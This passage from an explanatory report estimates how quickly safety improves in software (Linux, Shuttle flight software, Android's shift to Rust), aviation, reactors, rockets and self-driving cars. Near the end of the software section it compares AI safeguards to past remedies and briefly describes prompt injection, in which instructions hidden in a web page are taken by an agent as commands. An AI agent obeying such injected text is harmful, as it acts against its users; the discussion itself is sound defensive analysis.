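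Reports of OpenBSD vulnerabilities could also have declined because searchers moved on to more popular software, so neither record shows how fast vulnerabilities disappear. A forecaster could reasonably use 10 to 30 years for old code in a project as careful as OpenBSD, but should leave a substantial chance that the rate in ordinary software hardly falls.

### The Linux kernel since 2024

The largest recent record comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, studied 6,464 entries from CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and followed repairs in six kernel versions that developers maintain for years. They counted each vulnerability once for every release it affected and found a median of 5.4 years from introduction to repair. More than 89 percent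 had been in the code for over a year, and only 1.4 percent for less than a month.

If these lifetimes were exponentially distributed, a median of 5.4 years would mean that the number of remaining vulnerabilities falls tenfold in about 18 years. This conversion is rough because the average is closer to the median than an exponential distribution predicts. The dates are also approximate. Linus Torvalds moved the kernel to a new record-keeping system in April 2005 without importing its earlier history, so nobody can use that system to trace a vulnerability further back.

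The median ranged from 3.0 years in the newest of the six versions to 7.3 years in the oldest. Przymus and colleagues conclude that developers repair newer kernels sooner. Some of the difference is probably because old versions contain mostly old code, and so mostly old vulnerabilities.

They also found almost no relation between how serious a vulnerability was and how long it lasted. The median lifetime was 2,115 days for vulnerabilities rated critical and 1,562 days for those rated low. Lifetimes are measured from when a vulnerability enters the code, usually long before anyone knows about it, so a more likely explanation than negligence is that serious vulnerabilities are no easier to find than minor ones.

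Repair is much faster than discovery. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) measured the time from a vulnerability's first public mention to its repair across about 9,800 projects. The median was 34 days, although the study counted only repairs made within a year, which lowers the median. In the kernel, half of all repairs add four lines of code or fewer. Most of a vulnerability's life therefore passes before anyone notices it, so better methods of discovery could in principle shorten lifetimes a great deal.

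### Whether AI-assisted discovery changes the rate

AI models can now read code and point out likely vulnerabilities, but the studies of vulnerability lifetimes can't show how much difference this makes. The records for the 11 open-source projects and for Firefox end in 2020, and the kernel study doesn't separate the vulnerabilities that AI found from the rest.

A jump in the number of reports also wouldn't show whether the code had become better or worse. In February 2024 the Linux kernel project began issuing its own CVE entries. Its rule is to issue one for anything that fixes "a weakness or an unexpected result", and the number of entries soon rose about tenfold without a comparable change in the quality of the code.

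Even with consistent counting, a surge in discoveries can mean that a program is nearly clean or that most of its vulnerabilities remain. The table compares two imaginary programs whose code changes only through repairs. Each has 1,000 vulnerabilities that people can find without AI, with an average lifetime of four years, so they would find 221 in the first year. In program A, AI makes searchers five times as fast at finding these 1,000. In program B, AI doesn't speed up that search, but it finds about 5 percent a year of another 10,000 vulnerabilities that people could never have found without it.

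| | Program A: faster search | Program B: new kinds of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Found in year 1 | 713 | 709 |
| Found in year 2 | 204 | 636 |
| Found in year 3 | 59 | 575 |
| Left after year 3 | 24 of 1,000 | 9,079 of 11,000 |

After one year, AI had more than tripled the number of vulnerabilities that each program's maintainers found. In program A, the time needed for vulnerabilities to fall tenfold dropped from 9.2 years to 1.8. In program B, however, more than four fifths of the vulnerabilities remain after three years. B's users may also be in more danger than before, because attackers with the same AI can now find vulnerabilities that nobody could find previously.

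Fuzzers, an earlier kind of automated search, give some reason to expect something like program B. They feed large numbers of unusual inputs to software until it misbehaves, and open-source developers widely adopted modern ones from about 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average lifetime of vulnerabilities in the 11 projects to rise at first, as fuzzers uncovered very old ones, and then to fall. They looked for this pattern in the Linux kernel by comparing memory errors, which fuzzers usually target, with other vulnerabilities. They found no visible difference up to 2020.

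The kernel's code for USB devices may help explain why. A researcher fuzzed it in 2017 and reported a batch of vulnerabilities, then reported another batch when he resumed in 2019. A different fuzzer then found more in versions that people had already fuzzed extensively. Each improvement in the tools exposed vulnerabilities that earlier tools had missed, some of them more than 13 years old.

Fuzzing may still have helped more than flaw lifetimes indicate. One fuzzer, syzkaller, had led to more than 3,000 repairs in the kernel, but most of those defects never received a CVE entry, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release. AI-assisted review could have the same unrecorded benefit if developers use it before they publish new code.

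One way to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain is to search the same code twice, independently, and count how many turn up both times. If the first search finds a vulnerabilities, the second finds b, and c of them are the same, the total is roughly

N ≈ a × b / c

Suppose an AI model finds 60 vulnerabilities in a program and a human team finds 50. If 30 are the same, the program had about 100 in total, and the two searches together have found 80 of them. If only 3 are the same, it had about 1,000, and almost 900 are still there. These estimates assume that all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find. Both searches will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. Two runs of the same model would give a particularly poor estimate, because they are likely to miss the same vulnerabilities.

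Faster discovery also helps only as far as maintainers can keep up with repairs. If the maintainers of program A can repair 300 vulnerabilities a year, removing 900 of the 1,000 will take at least three years, however quickly AI finds them. Przymus and colleagues argue that the main effort in repairing the kernel goes into diagnosing each problem and coordinating the repair across versions, rather than writing the few lines of code. AI might speed up that work too. Users would still have to install the repairs, and until they do, attackers can use each published repair to find the flaw it fixes.

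## How fast better practice lowers the flaws in new software

Software becomes safer when programmers make fewer mistakes, as well as when they repair old ones. The usual measure of how often they make mistakes is defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code. Records show different rates of improvement. In popular open-source projects, a new line of code was as likely to introduce a suspected vulnerability in 2020 as in 2016. Between 2019 and 2024, however, Google reduced one large class of vulnerabilities in its Android phone operating system at a rate that would produce a tenfold drop in about six years.

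### The Space Shuttle's flight software

NASA's Space Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011, and the engineers who wrote its software kept unusually full records. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes a program of about 420,000 lines that controlled the engines, steering and landing. When engineers found a defect, they removed it, identified its root cause, fixed the flaw in their process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar mistakes. About 275 people looked after this program and another 1.4 million lines of software used to build and test it.

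Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, counts 2,764 errors that he and other engineers found before the first flight, and estimates that about 55 of them could have killed the crew. By the late 1990s, errors had become rare. Ogletree (2001), in *Space Shuttle GPCF*, gives an average of less than 0.1 defects per thousand modified lines over the previous five years.

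Error rates depend heavily on which lines are counted. In 1996, the three latest releases had one known error each, or about 0.002 per thousand lines of the whole program. But a typical release changed only about 45,000 lines (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004, *Defect evolution in a product line environment*), so one error per release is about 0.02 per thousand changed lines, roughly nine times the first rate.

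Counts for recent releases also leave out errors that nobody has found yet. When NASA lost the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the shuttle software still contained more than 300 errors that people found over the next 25 years. The crew of the second flight had exposed one dangerous error in 1981, while practising an emergency landing in Spain in a simulator with all three engines out. All four main computers froze because they ran the same program. A backup system took over, but the first flight had flown with the same error on board.

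NASA's estimates of the risk from software errors fell slowly. Orr cites a 1 in 600 risk that a software error would destroy the first flight during ascent, and 1 in 4,400 by 2011. At that pace, a tenfold fall takes about 35 years. The real improvement was faster, because the earlier figure counts only software failures in which the ejection seats also fail to save the crew. If the seats would have worked half the time, a tenfold fall took about 26 years. Both estimates come from a risk model, and the flight record is too short to confirm them. By the zero-failure formula, 135 flights without a software disaster rule out only risks above about 1 in 45.

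The low defect density also depended on changing the program slowly. A release took about three years from first requirement to flight, although engineers worked on several at once. NASA left some harmless defects in place because any edit might introduce a worse one, and Zelkowitz and Rus found proposed changes that had waited more than nine years. When Ogletree's organisation had to write a large new feature, a filter for commands to the Shuttle's cargo, it found more errors than expected and delivered two months late. The feature was at least twice the size of any change to that part of the software in 13 years. The Shuttle's record is therefore better evidence about small edits to a stable program than about new software.

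### Companies that changed their methods

In the early 1990s many companies adopted the Capability Maturity Model, a scale from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that rates how disciplined an organisation's programming is. The Shuttle project was the first to receive the top rating. *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues, 1994) collected results from 13 organisations that used the model. Five of them reported how quickly the number of defects found after release had fallen. The last column below converts their figures.

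| Fall in defect reports per year | Length of record | Time to a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 94% and 70% (two organisations) | 1 to 1.5 years | 0.8 and 1.9 years |
| 39% | 9 years | 4.7 years |
| 11% | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 3.5 years | 22 years |

The two fastest improvements deserve little weight, because one organisation probably benefited from a major release near the start of its record, after which it wrote much less new code, and the other started with a high defect density. The nine-year record is more impressive. It covers successive releases with substantial new code, and users reported no defects in the new and modified code of the last one. But the Shuttle's software contractor was among the 13 organisations, and Herbsleb and colleagues kept the figures anonymous, so the nine-year record may not be independent of the Shuttle record.

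Herbsleb and colleagues warn that all 13 organisations had good experiences with the model and supplied data from projects that had succeeded, so they treat the results as a sign of what is possible in a supportive environment. They also compare each organisation only with its own past, because companies define a defect and a line of code differently. Industry averages, such as those published by the consultant Capers Jones, are weaker evidence because a change in which companies contribute, or in how they count, can look like a change in quality.

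At the computer company Bull HN, one of the 13, programmers began to inspect one another's repairs before release. The number of faulty repairs halved, although only about 13 percent of the inspections found any defect. Herbsleb and colleagues suggest that people worked more carefully because they knew somebody would check, or that other reforms had reduced their mistakes. Defects reported by Bull HN's customers still fell by only 7 to 10 percent a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take 22 to 32 years.

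### A level record in open source

GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) reports that a line of code written in 2020 was just as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, ran its analysis tool CodeQL on every change to several thousand popular open-source projects over five years. CodeQL searches code for patterns that often indicate a vulnerability.

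GitHub applied the same searches to every change, so improvements in the tool can't have hidden a decline. However, CodeQL raises some false alarms and detects only the patterns written into it, so it would have missed any improvement if programmers had learned to avoid subtler mistakes. GitHub also gives no margin of error. Still, if density had been falling tenfold every 20 years, a line from 2020 would have been 37 percent less likely to introduce a vulnerability than one from 2016. At the pace of the best long record in the table above, it would have been 86 percent less likely.

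A constant flaw density means that the number of new flaws rises with the amount of code. It also suggests that four years of general progress in tools and training did little to reduce flaw density in the average project, perhaps partly because new programmers kept arriving and had to learn the same lessons. The Shuttle's engineers and the best of the 13 organisations had managers who paid for improvement over many years.

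### Android's move to memory-safe languages

Android improved faster by changing the languages its programmers used. In C and C++, programmers manage memory themselves, and a mistake can let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. Attackers can use this to steal data or take over a device. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Around 2019, Android's developers began to prioritize them for new code.

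In a 2024 post on its security blog, Google reported that memory errors had caused 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. The yearly number fell from 223 to a projected 36. Five years separate the two counts, so

T = 5 × ln 10 / ln(223 / 36) ≈ 6.3 years

The figure of 36 is extrapolated from 27 vulnerabilities in the first nine months of 2024. That count is so small that chance alone makes any value between about 5 and 8 years plausible. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent in 2025.

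Other vulnerabilities did not decline. If the 223 memory errors were 76 percent of the total, Android had about 293 vulnerabilities in 2019, of which 70 had other causes. A similar calculation for 2024 gives about 150, of which 114 had other causes. The total roughly halved in five years, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take about 17 years. The increase in other vulnerabilities might only mean that Android had more code or that more people were searching it. Google also argues that memory errors tend to be more severe and that attackers are more likely to exploit them, in which case the danger to users fell faster than the total. But applying the 6.3-year figure to Android's security as a whole would be too optimistic.

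### Why the total fell while the old code stayed

In 2024, most of Android was still old C and C++ code that its developers had not rewritten. Google used a simulation to show why the number of vulnerabilities can fall anyway. The simulated program doubles in size every six years, and its programmers take ten years to switch new work to memory-safe languages. The average vulnerability lasts 2.5 years before someone finds and fixes it, so code has fewer flaws as it ages. By the end of the simulation, the program has more memory-unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory errors.

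As a simpler example, suppose programmers add 100 memory errors a year to a program and the errors last 2.5 years on average, so the program contains about 250 at any time. The programmers then steadily cut the amount of new unsafe code to zero over ten years.

| Year | New memory errors per year | Memory errors in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 250 |
| 5 | 50 | 179 |
| 10 | 0 | 61 |
| 15 | 0 | 8 |

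In the first ten years, programmers add as much unsafe code as they used to write in five, but the number of memory errors still falls by three quarters because repairs remove about a third of the existing errors each year and fewer new ones are added over time. The tenfold fall takes about 12 years, compared with 5.8 years if programmers stopped writing unsafe code at once.

Android did better than this example. If its developers had written no unsafe code after 2019, and flaws had an average lifetime of 2.5 years, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 30 by 2024. The projected count for 2024 was almost as low, at 36, even though, according to Vander Stoep, Google's own Android programmers were still adding much more C++ than Rust until 2022 and similar amounts of each in 2024. Under the simulation's assumptions, the change of language therefore can't explain the whole decline.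 Google suggests that its parallel work on the safety of the old code helped. People may also have found flaws faster than the simulation assumes. Or they may have searched less in the later years, although Google says that reports were unusually high in 2023, when the count rose slightly.

The simulation and the vulnerability lifetimes it uses both leave out flaws that nobody can yet find. If better methods expose many of these flaws, programmers may have to rewrite old code after all.

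### Is Rust a thousand times safer?

Vander Stoep claims that Android's Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. Developers have found one potential vulnerability of this kind in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in C and C++.

The one case was in a component called CrabbyAVIF, whose code could write past the end of its allotted memory, but developers fixed the flaw before any public release. Android's memory allocator had also placed guard pages around the affected memory, so the flaw would have crashed the program instead of giving an attacker control.

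A single event is thin evidence, but chance is not the main problem with the claim. If x is the expected number of discoveries in 5 million lines, the probability of finding one or none is

P = e^(−x) × (1 + x)

This falls to 5 percent when x is about 4.74, so the 95 percent upper limit is 4.74 / 5, or about 0.95 vulnerabilities per million lines. Even at that limit, Rust's density would be just over a thousand times lower.

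But the limit applies only to vulnerabilities that people have found, and the Rust code is younger than the C and C++ code. Suppose the Rust code is 1.5 years old on average and a vulnerability typically takes four years to find. People would then have found about 31 percent of its vulnerabilities, and the upper limit would be about 3 per million lines, which would make Rust at least 330 times safer. The share found could be lower, because fewer researchers may know how to search Rust code. Even if people had found only one vulnerability in a hundred, the limit would be about 95 per million lines, less than a tenth of the figure for C and C++. The exact multiple is uncertain, but a reduction of at least tenfold seems very likely.

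Programmers sometimes have to mark a section of Rust as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4 percent of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in these unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep thinks they contain fewer because most of Rust's checks still apply inside the blocks, programmers keep the blocks separate from other code, and reviewers examine them closely.

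Android's developers undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++. Because this measure covers many kinds of mistake, it suggests that Rust's overall improvement is closer to fourfold than to a thousandfold. Many of the same programmers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though teams may still choose Rust for the tasks that suit it best.

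### From a known problem to a common remedy

The 6.3 years for Android begin in 2019, decades after engineers learned about memory errors. The full history includes an invention delay, from when people recognise a problem to the first workable remedy, and an adoption delay, from that remedy to its wide use in new software.

Two common attacks on websites show how much these delays vary. In SQL injection, a website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database reveal or delete its contents. In cross-site scripting, a website displays one visitor's text without checking it for code, and other visitors' browsers run that code. The dates below are approximate because each remedy had forerunners and came into wide use gradually.

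| Flaw | Widely known | Workable remedy | Wide use in new software | Invention delay | Adoption delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in operating systems | 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the internet | 2015, first stable version of Rust | About 2025 in Android, later elsewhere | 27 years | 10 years or more |
| SQL injection | 1998 | Before 1998, commands that keep data separate | About 2010, through web frameworks | None | 12 years or more |
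| Cross-site scripting | 2000 | About 2010, page templates that neutralise code automatically | Late 2010s | About 10 years | 5 to 10 years |

Other starting dates are defensible. Engineers had described memory errors as a security problem by 1972, and counting from then would lengthen that invention delay to 43 years. Java has offered memory safety to ordinary applications since 1995, but operating systems need closer control over the hardware than Java allows.

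A remedy can also exist for years without ending the problem. Programmers could prevent SQL injection before most of them had heard of it, yet in 2023 criminals used it against the file-transfer program MOVEit and stole data from more than a thousand organisations. Old programs stay in use, and programmers can still build database queries unsafely by joining pieces of text. The adoption delay in the table ends when most new software uses the remedy, but existing flaws take years longer to disappear.

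Google describes three earlier generations of defence against memory errors. Developers first repaired vulnerabilities after discovery, then added protections that made them harder to exploit, and later used tools such as fuzzers to find them before attackers did. Each generation helped, but programmers kept adding new memory errors, so the work never ended and the number of flaws never fell for long.

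### What the remedies needed

Each remedy depended on a precise rule about what software must never do. To prevent memory errors, a program must never use memory outside the space currently allocated to it. To prevent SQL injection, the database must never treat a visitor's text as part of a command. To prevent cross-site scripting, the browser must never run a visitor's text as code. The last rule was harder to enforce because text that is harmless in a paragraph can be dangerous inside a link or a script, so the template has to track where each piece of text will appear.

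A precise rule lets a compiler, database or template check every line without relying on the programmer's care. Human inspection is less reliable, even in the best organisations. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes a problem during the shuttle *Endeavour*'s rendezvous with an Intelsat satellite, caused by comparing numbers stored at different precisions. The contractor's code inspection rules did not forbid this, so an inspector could have followed them perfectly and still approved the mistake.

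Rust also had to be practical to adopt. Google chose to make it work alongside existing C++ instead of replacing all of that code, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million towards that work. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. A remedy that slows programmers down will probably spread less quickly unless customers or regulators insist on it.

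Some AI safeguards have a rule of this kind. A developer can specify that an agent may connect to only three named internet addresses, or may not spend more than $100 without approval. Software outside the model can enforce the rule whatever the model outputs. That software may have flaws, and the permissions may be too broad, but these are familiar engineering problems. The invention delay is largely over for such safeguards, and Android is a reasonable guide to the pace of improvement once developers adopt them seriously.

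Filters and refusals have no such rule, because nobody has formally specified what counts as help with a weapon. Instructions hidden in a web page are more like SQL injection, since an agent that reads the page treats data as a command. But a language model receives data and commands as a single stream of text, without the separation that fixed the problem in databases. Developers can still set precise limits on what an agent may do after reading untrusted text, even though the model's judgement is imprecise, but these limits make the agent somewhat less useful.

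Nobody knows how long the invention delay will last for safeguards that depend on the model's judgement. The three cases above suggest anything from zero to several decades, and the delay may be longer, because the table includes only problems for which somebody found a remedy. Until somebody invents one for these safeguards, developers are limited to the kind of progress that GitHub and the 13 organisations recorded, which ranges from no measurable fall to a tenfold fall in about five years with sustained effort and good management.

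## How fast aircraft, reactors, rockets and self-driving cars became safer

Operators of aircraft, reactors, rockets and self-driving cars record how much they use them as well as how often they fail, so a forecaster can calculate failure rates directly. Software records mostly count flaws, because few people log how much each program is used. Fatal accidents per airline flight take about 25 years to fall tenfold. The failure rates of two new rockets fell tenfold in roughly 5 to 12 years, but they started very high. For reactors and self-driving cars, the estimated speed of improvement depends on a handful of events.

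### Airliners

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares 2006–2015 with 2016–2025. The number of flights rose by 22 percent, while accidents of every kind became rarer. The times in the last column are based on the ten years between the midpoints of the two decades.

| Accidents counted, per flight | Fall in the rate between the two decades | Time to a tenfold fall |
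|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 60% | 25 years |
| Hull losses (aircraft destroyed or not worth repairing) | 58% | 27 years |
| All accidents | 35% | 53 years |

The last row falls slowly partly because it includes many minor events. Ten of the 36 accidents in 2025 were tail strikes, in which the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway, and none of those ten injured anyone. The first row is based on few events, with 31 fatal accidents in the later decade and about twice as many in the earlier one, so chance alone makes any value between 17 and 47 years plausible.

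Estimates that compare single years are even less reliable. In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026), the fatal accident rate fell from 0.39 per million flights in 2005 to 0.09 in 2025. At that pace, a tenfold fall would take 31 years. But Airbus and Boeing both left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Adding it lengthens the estimate to 37 years. IATA, the airlines' trade association, included the crash. It counted 8 fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 0.21 per million, across a wider range of aircraft, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

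### New designs and operating experience

Airbus sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology. It calculates each generation's accident rate over the previous ten years and stops calculating it once the generation makes fewer than a million flights a year.

| Generation | First in service | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
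| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (1981) | 4.48 (1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (2008) | 3.24 (2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) | 0.44 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire, in which a computer can stop pilots from exceeding safe limits | 0.04 (2025) | 0.10 (2025) |

The fall from 2.45 to 0.04 in 44 years is also about tenfold every 25 years, although it compares the oldest designs with only the newest. Some improvements closely match changes in technology. Fatal crashes of working aircraft into the ground were 87 percent rarer in generation 3 than in generation 2, and fatal losses of control were 91 percent rarer in generation 4 than in generation 3. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* records no fatal loss of control in a generation 4 aircraft in the past decade.

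Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4 flights in 2025. Boeing's figures show how often each model, over its whole history, had a crash that killed someone and destroyed the aircraft. They suggest a more complicated pattern.

| Model | Fatal hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|
| Boeing 737-100 and -200 | 0.87 |
| Boeing 737-300 to -500 | 0.27 |
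| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 0.08 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 0.27 |
| Airbus A320 family, before the neo | 0.07 |

The 737-600 to -900 belong to generation 3 and lack the fly-by-wire protections of the A320, yet their record is almost as good. They had the advantage of entering service about ten years after the A320, when airlines and airports were already safer. Even so, part of the gap between generations 3 and 4 is probably due to the age of the older generation 3 models and the airlines that still fly them. A new design can also undo progress. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, after Boeing added a flight-control function that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

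Neither company measures how much of the improvement came from new designs and how much from operating experience, but a rough calculation helps a little. Generation 4 aircraft made 59 percent of flights in 2025 and generation 3 made the rest, so the weighted average of the two rates in the table is about 0.08 fatal accidents per million flights. If every flight had used a generation 3 aircraft, the rate would have been 0.14. Replacing generation 3 with generation 4 has therefore lowered the rate by about 42 percent at most, and much of that replacement happened before 2016. The 60 percent fall between Boeing's two decades must have had other causes as well.

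One factor is the retirement of the last generation 2 aircraft, which is another effect of new designs. Other factors affected aircraft and crews already in service. In the 1980s airlines adopted crew resource management, which trains crews to question each other's decisions. Later they adopted formal systems for finding hazards before they cause accidents. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits regulation, safety culture and training with a notable part of the progress. The 25-year figure thus includes at least two replacements of the world's fleet, so it does not measure how fast engineers repair a fixed design.

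### Reactors

The trend for nuclear power depends on what counts as an accident. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted accidents that cost at least $20 million in 2013 prices, including some at fuel plants and other sites that serve reactors. They found 44 before 1980 and 59 from 1980 to 2014. The world's reactors had run for roughly 2,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) by 1980 and ran for about 14,000 more by the end of 2014. So the rate fell from about 0.022 to 0.004 accidents per reactor-year. Since the two periods are centred about 25 years apart, a tenfold fall at that pace would take about 35 years.

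Most of that fall came before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Wheatley and colleagues found a clear decline up to then and no statistically significant decline afterwards. From 1990 to 2014 the rate averaged 0.0034, with a standard error of 0.0006, and they expected it to stay roughly stable. Some improvement may be hidden, because the industry seems to have reported more small accidents after 1980. The median cost per accident fell from $283 million to $77 million.

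The cost of the worst accidents did not fall with the median cost. In the data since 1980, an accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times as rare. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents in the database. Nuclear power became much safer when measured by the number of accidents, but not when measured by total damage. Total damage is closer to what worries people about AI, but it is almost useless for estimating a trend because a single event can double it.

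Reactor cores have melted more often than the industry's own risk models predicted. The models put the frequency of core damage at about one event per 10,000 reactor-years. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) points out that this implies about one event by then, but there had been three to five, depending on whether Fukushima's three melted cores count as one event or three. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* uses a broader definition and finds 10 events in 19,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,900.

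A forecaster who counts only Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 can't estimate precisely how fast reactors became safer. Reactors ran for about 4,000 reactor-years up to the end of 1986 and about 15,000 from then to the end of 2021. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the rate fell from one accident per 2,000 reactor-years to one per 15,000, and a tenfold fall takes about 29 years. If it counts as three, the later rate is one per 5,000 and a tenfold fall takes 63 years. The risk per reactor-year may also not have fallen. If it had stayed constant, each of the three accidents would have had a 21 percent chance of happening in the earlier period, and the chance of two or more happening then would have been about one in nine.

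Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, tested directly for learning. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents, so they used lists compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and by Sovacool. They estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning, depending on the list. With so few events, however, they could easily have missed a real improvement.

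Engineers changed reactor designs and methods after accidents. An experimental American reactor, EBR-I, went out of control in the 1950s. Designers now have to ensure that a rise in power weakens the nuclear reaction. The 1957 fire at Windscale in England helped establish the practice of putting several barriers between the fuel and the public. After Three Mile Island, operators trained on full replicas of their own control rooms and followed new emergency instructions. Fukushima lost its electricity supply, and newer designs aim to cool the core for long periods without electricity. Each change addressed the previous accident, but the next major accident happened in a different way.

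### Rockets

Rockets fail often enough that a trend can show within tens of flights. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) covers 795 American orbital launches from 1980 to 2015. In 52 launches (6.5 percent), the rocket did not deliver every payload properly. Errors in design and in manufacturing or preparation occurred at a steady pace over the 36 years, with "no obvious maturity growth". Weather stopped causing failures after 1996, however, probably because launch rules became stricter and forecasts improved.

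Go and colleagues think the steady pace reflects the variety of rockets. The record mixes more than a dozen rocket families, and engineers kept updating each one, so lessons from one rocket applied only partly to the next. The pattern differs when individual rockets are tracked by flight number. The table does this for Europe's Ariane 5 and SpaceX's Falcon 9, counting any flight that lost a payload or left it in the wrong orbit.

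| Rocket | Failures in flights 1–10 | Failures in flights 11–50 | Failures in flights 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Falcon 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both together | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |

The combined rate fell twentyfold between the first column and the last. The midpoints of those two groups of flights are about 15 years apart for Ariane 5 and about 7 for Falcon 9. If both rockets improved twentyfold, a tenfold fall took about 12 years for Ariane 5 and about 5 for Falcon 9.

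Seven failures are a small sample, and both rockets were successful enough to reach a hundredth flight. SpaceX's earlier Falcon 1 failed on its first three flights, succeeded on the next two and was then retired, so nobody knows how reliable it would have become. Failure rates can also return to earlier levels when a new version is introduced. Ariane 5's fourteenth flight, the first of a more powerful version, failed when its new engine nozzle gave way. Engineers strengthened the nozzle before that version flew again. The Space Shuttle's safety improved less clearly, with crews lost on flights 25 and 113 out of 135.

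### Whether organisations learn more from failure

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai concluded from rocket launches that organisations learn more from failure than from success. They studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Using a statistical model, they related each launch's chance of failure to the organisation's past successes and failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations kept 89 percent of what they learned from failures after a year, but only 34 percent of what they learned from successes. At those rates, they would keep about 79 percent of what they learned from failures and 12 percent of what they learned from successes after two years.

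Their main example is the Space Shuttle. In 2002 insulating foam broke off during a launch of *Atlantis* and struck a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Soon afterwards a foam strike destroyed *Columbia*, and an inquiry recommended 29 changes. Desai advises organisations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for disasters (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

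The advice is sensible, but the statistics behind the general finding are in doubt. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that this kind of analysis can indicate learning where none exists. They generated 1,000 random attempts, each with the same 1 percent chance of failure, so there was no learning to detect. When they fitted the usual model, it produced a statistically significant effect about half the time, instead of the expected rate of about 5 percent.

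The error comes from how the counts build up. If a record is divided into stretches that each end with a failure, the number of past failures stays the same within a stretch while the number of past successes rises. In the model, accumulated successes therefore appear to lead to failure. When the count of failures goes up by one, a new run of successes begins, so the failure appears to have caused the improvement.

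Bennett and Snyder also studied liver transplants with a method that avoids this problem by comparing each outcome with the next few operations. They found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failures. They did not rerun Madsen and Desai's data, and they accept that extra variables in a model can weaken the false effect. It seems best to treat the claim as unproven. The *Columbia* case shows that a disaster can force changes that a near miss did not, but not how much such changes lower the failure rate.

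### Self-driving cars

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. About eleven years later, in October 2020, the project's successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Driverless mileage grew slowly at first but reached 271.3 million miles in five areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver. Waymo gives these crash rates for its cars and for human drivers in the same places.

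| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because Americans don't report about 32 percent of them to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate for all injury crashes would be about 74 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 82 percent. The gap varies by city, from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco.

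Waymo's researchers have published their method and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, as eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported. Waymo has an interest in the result, but companies have to report these crashes to the US government, and Waymo publishes enough data for others to repeat the analysis.

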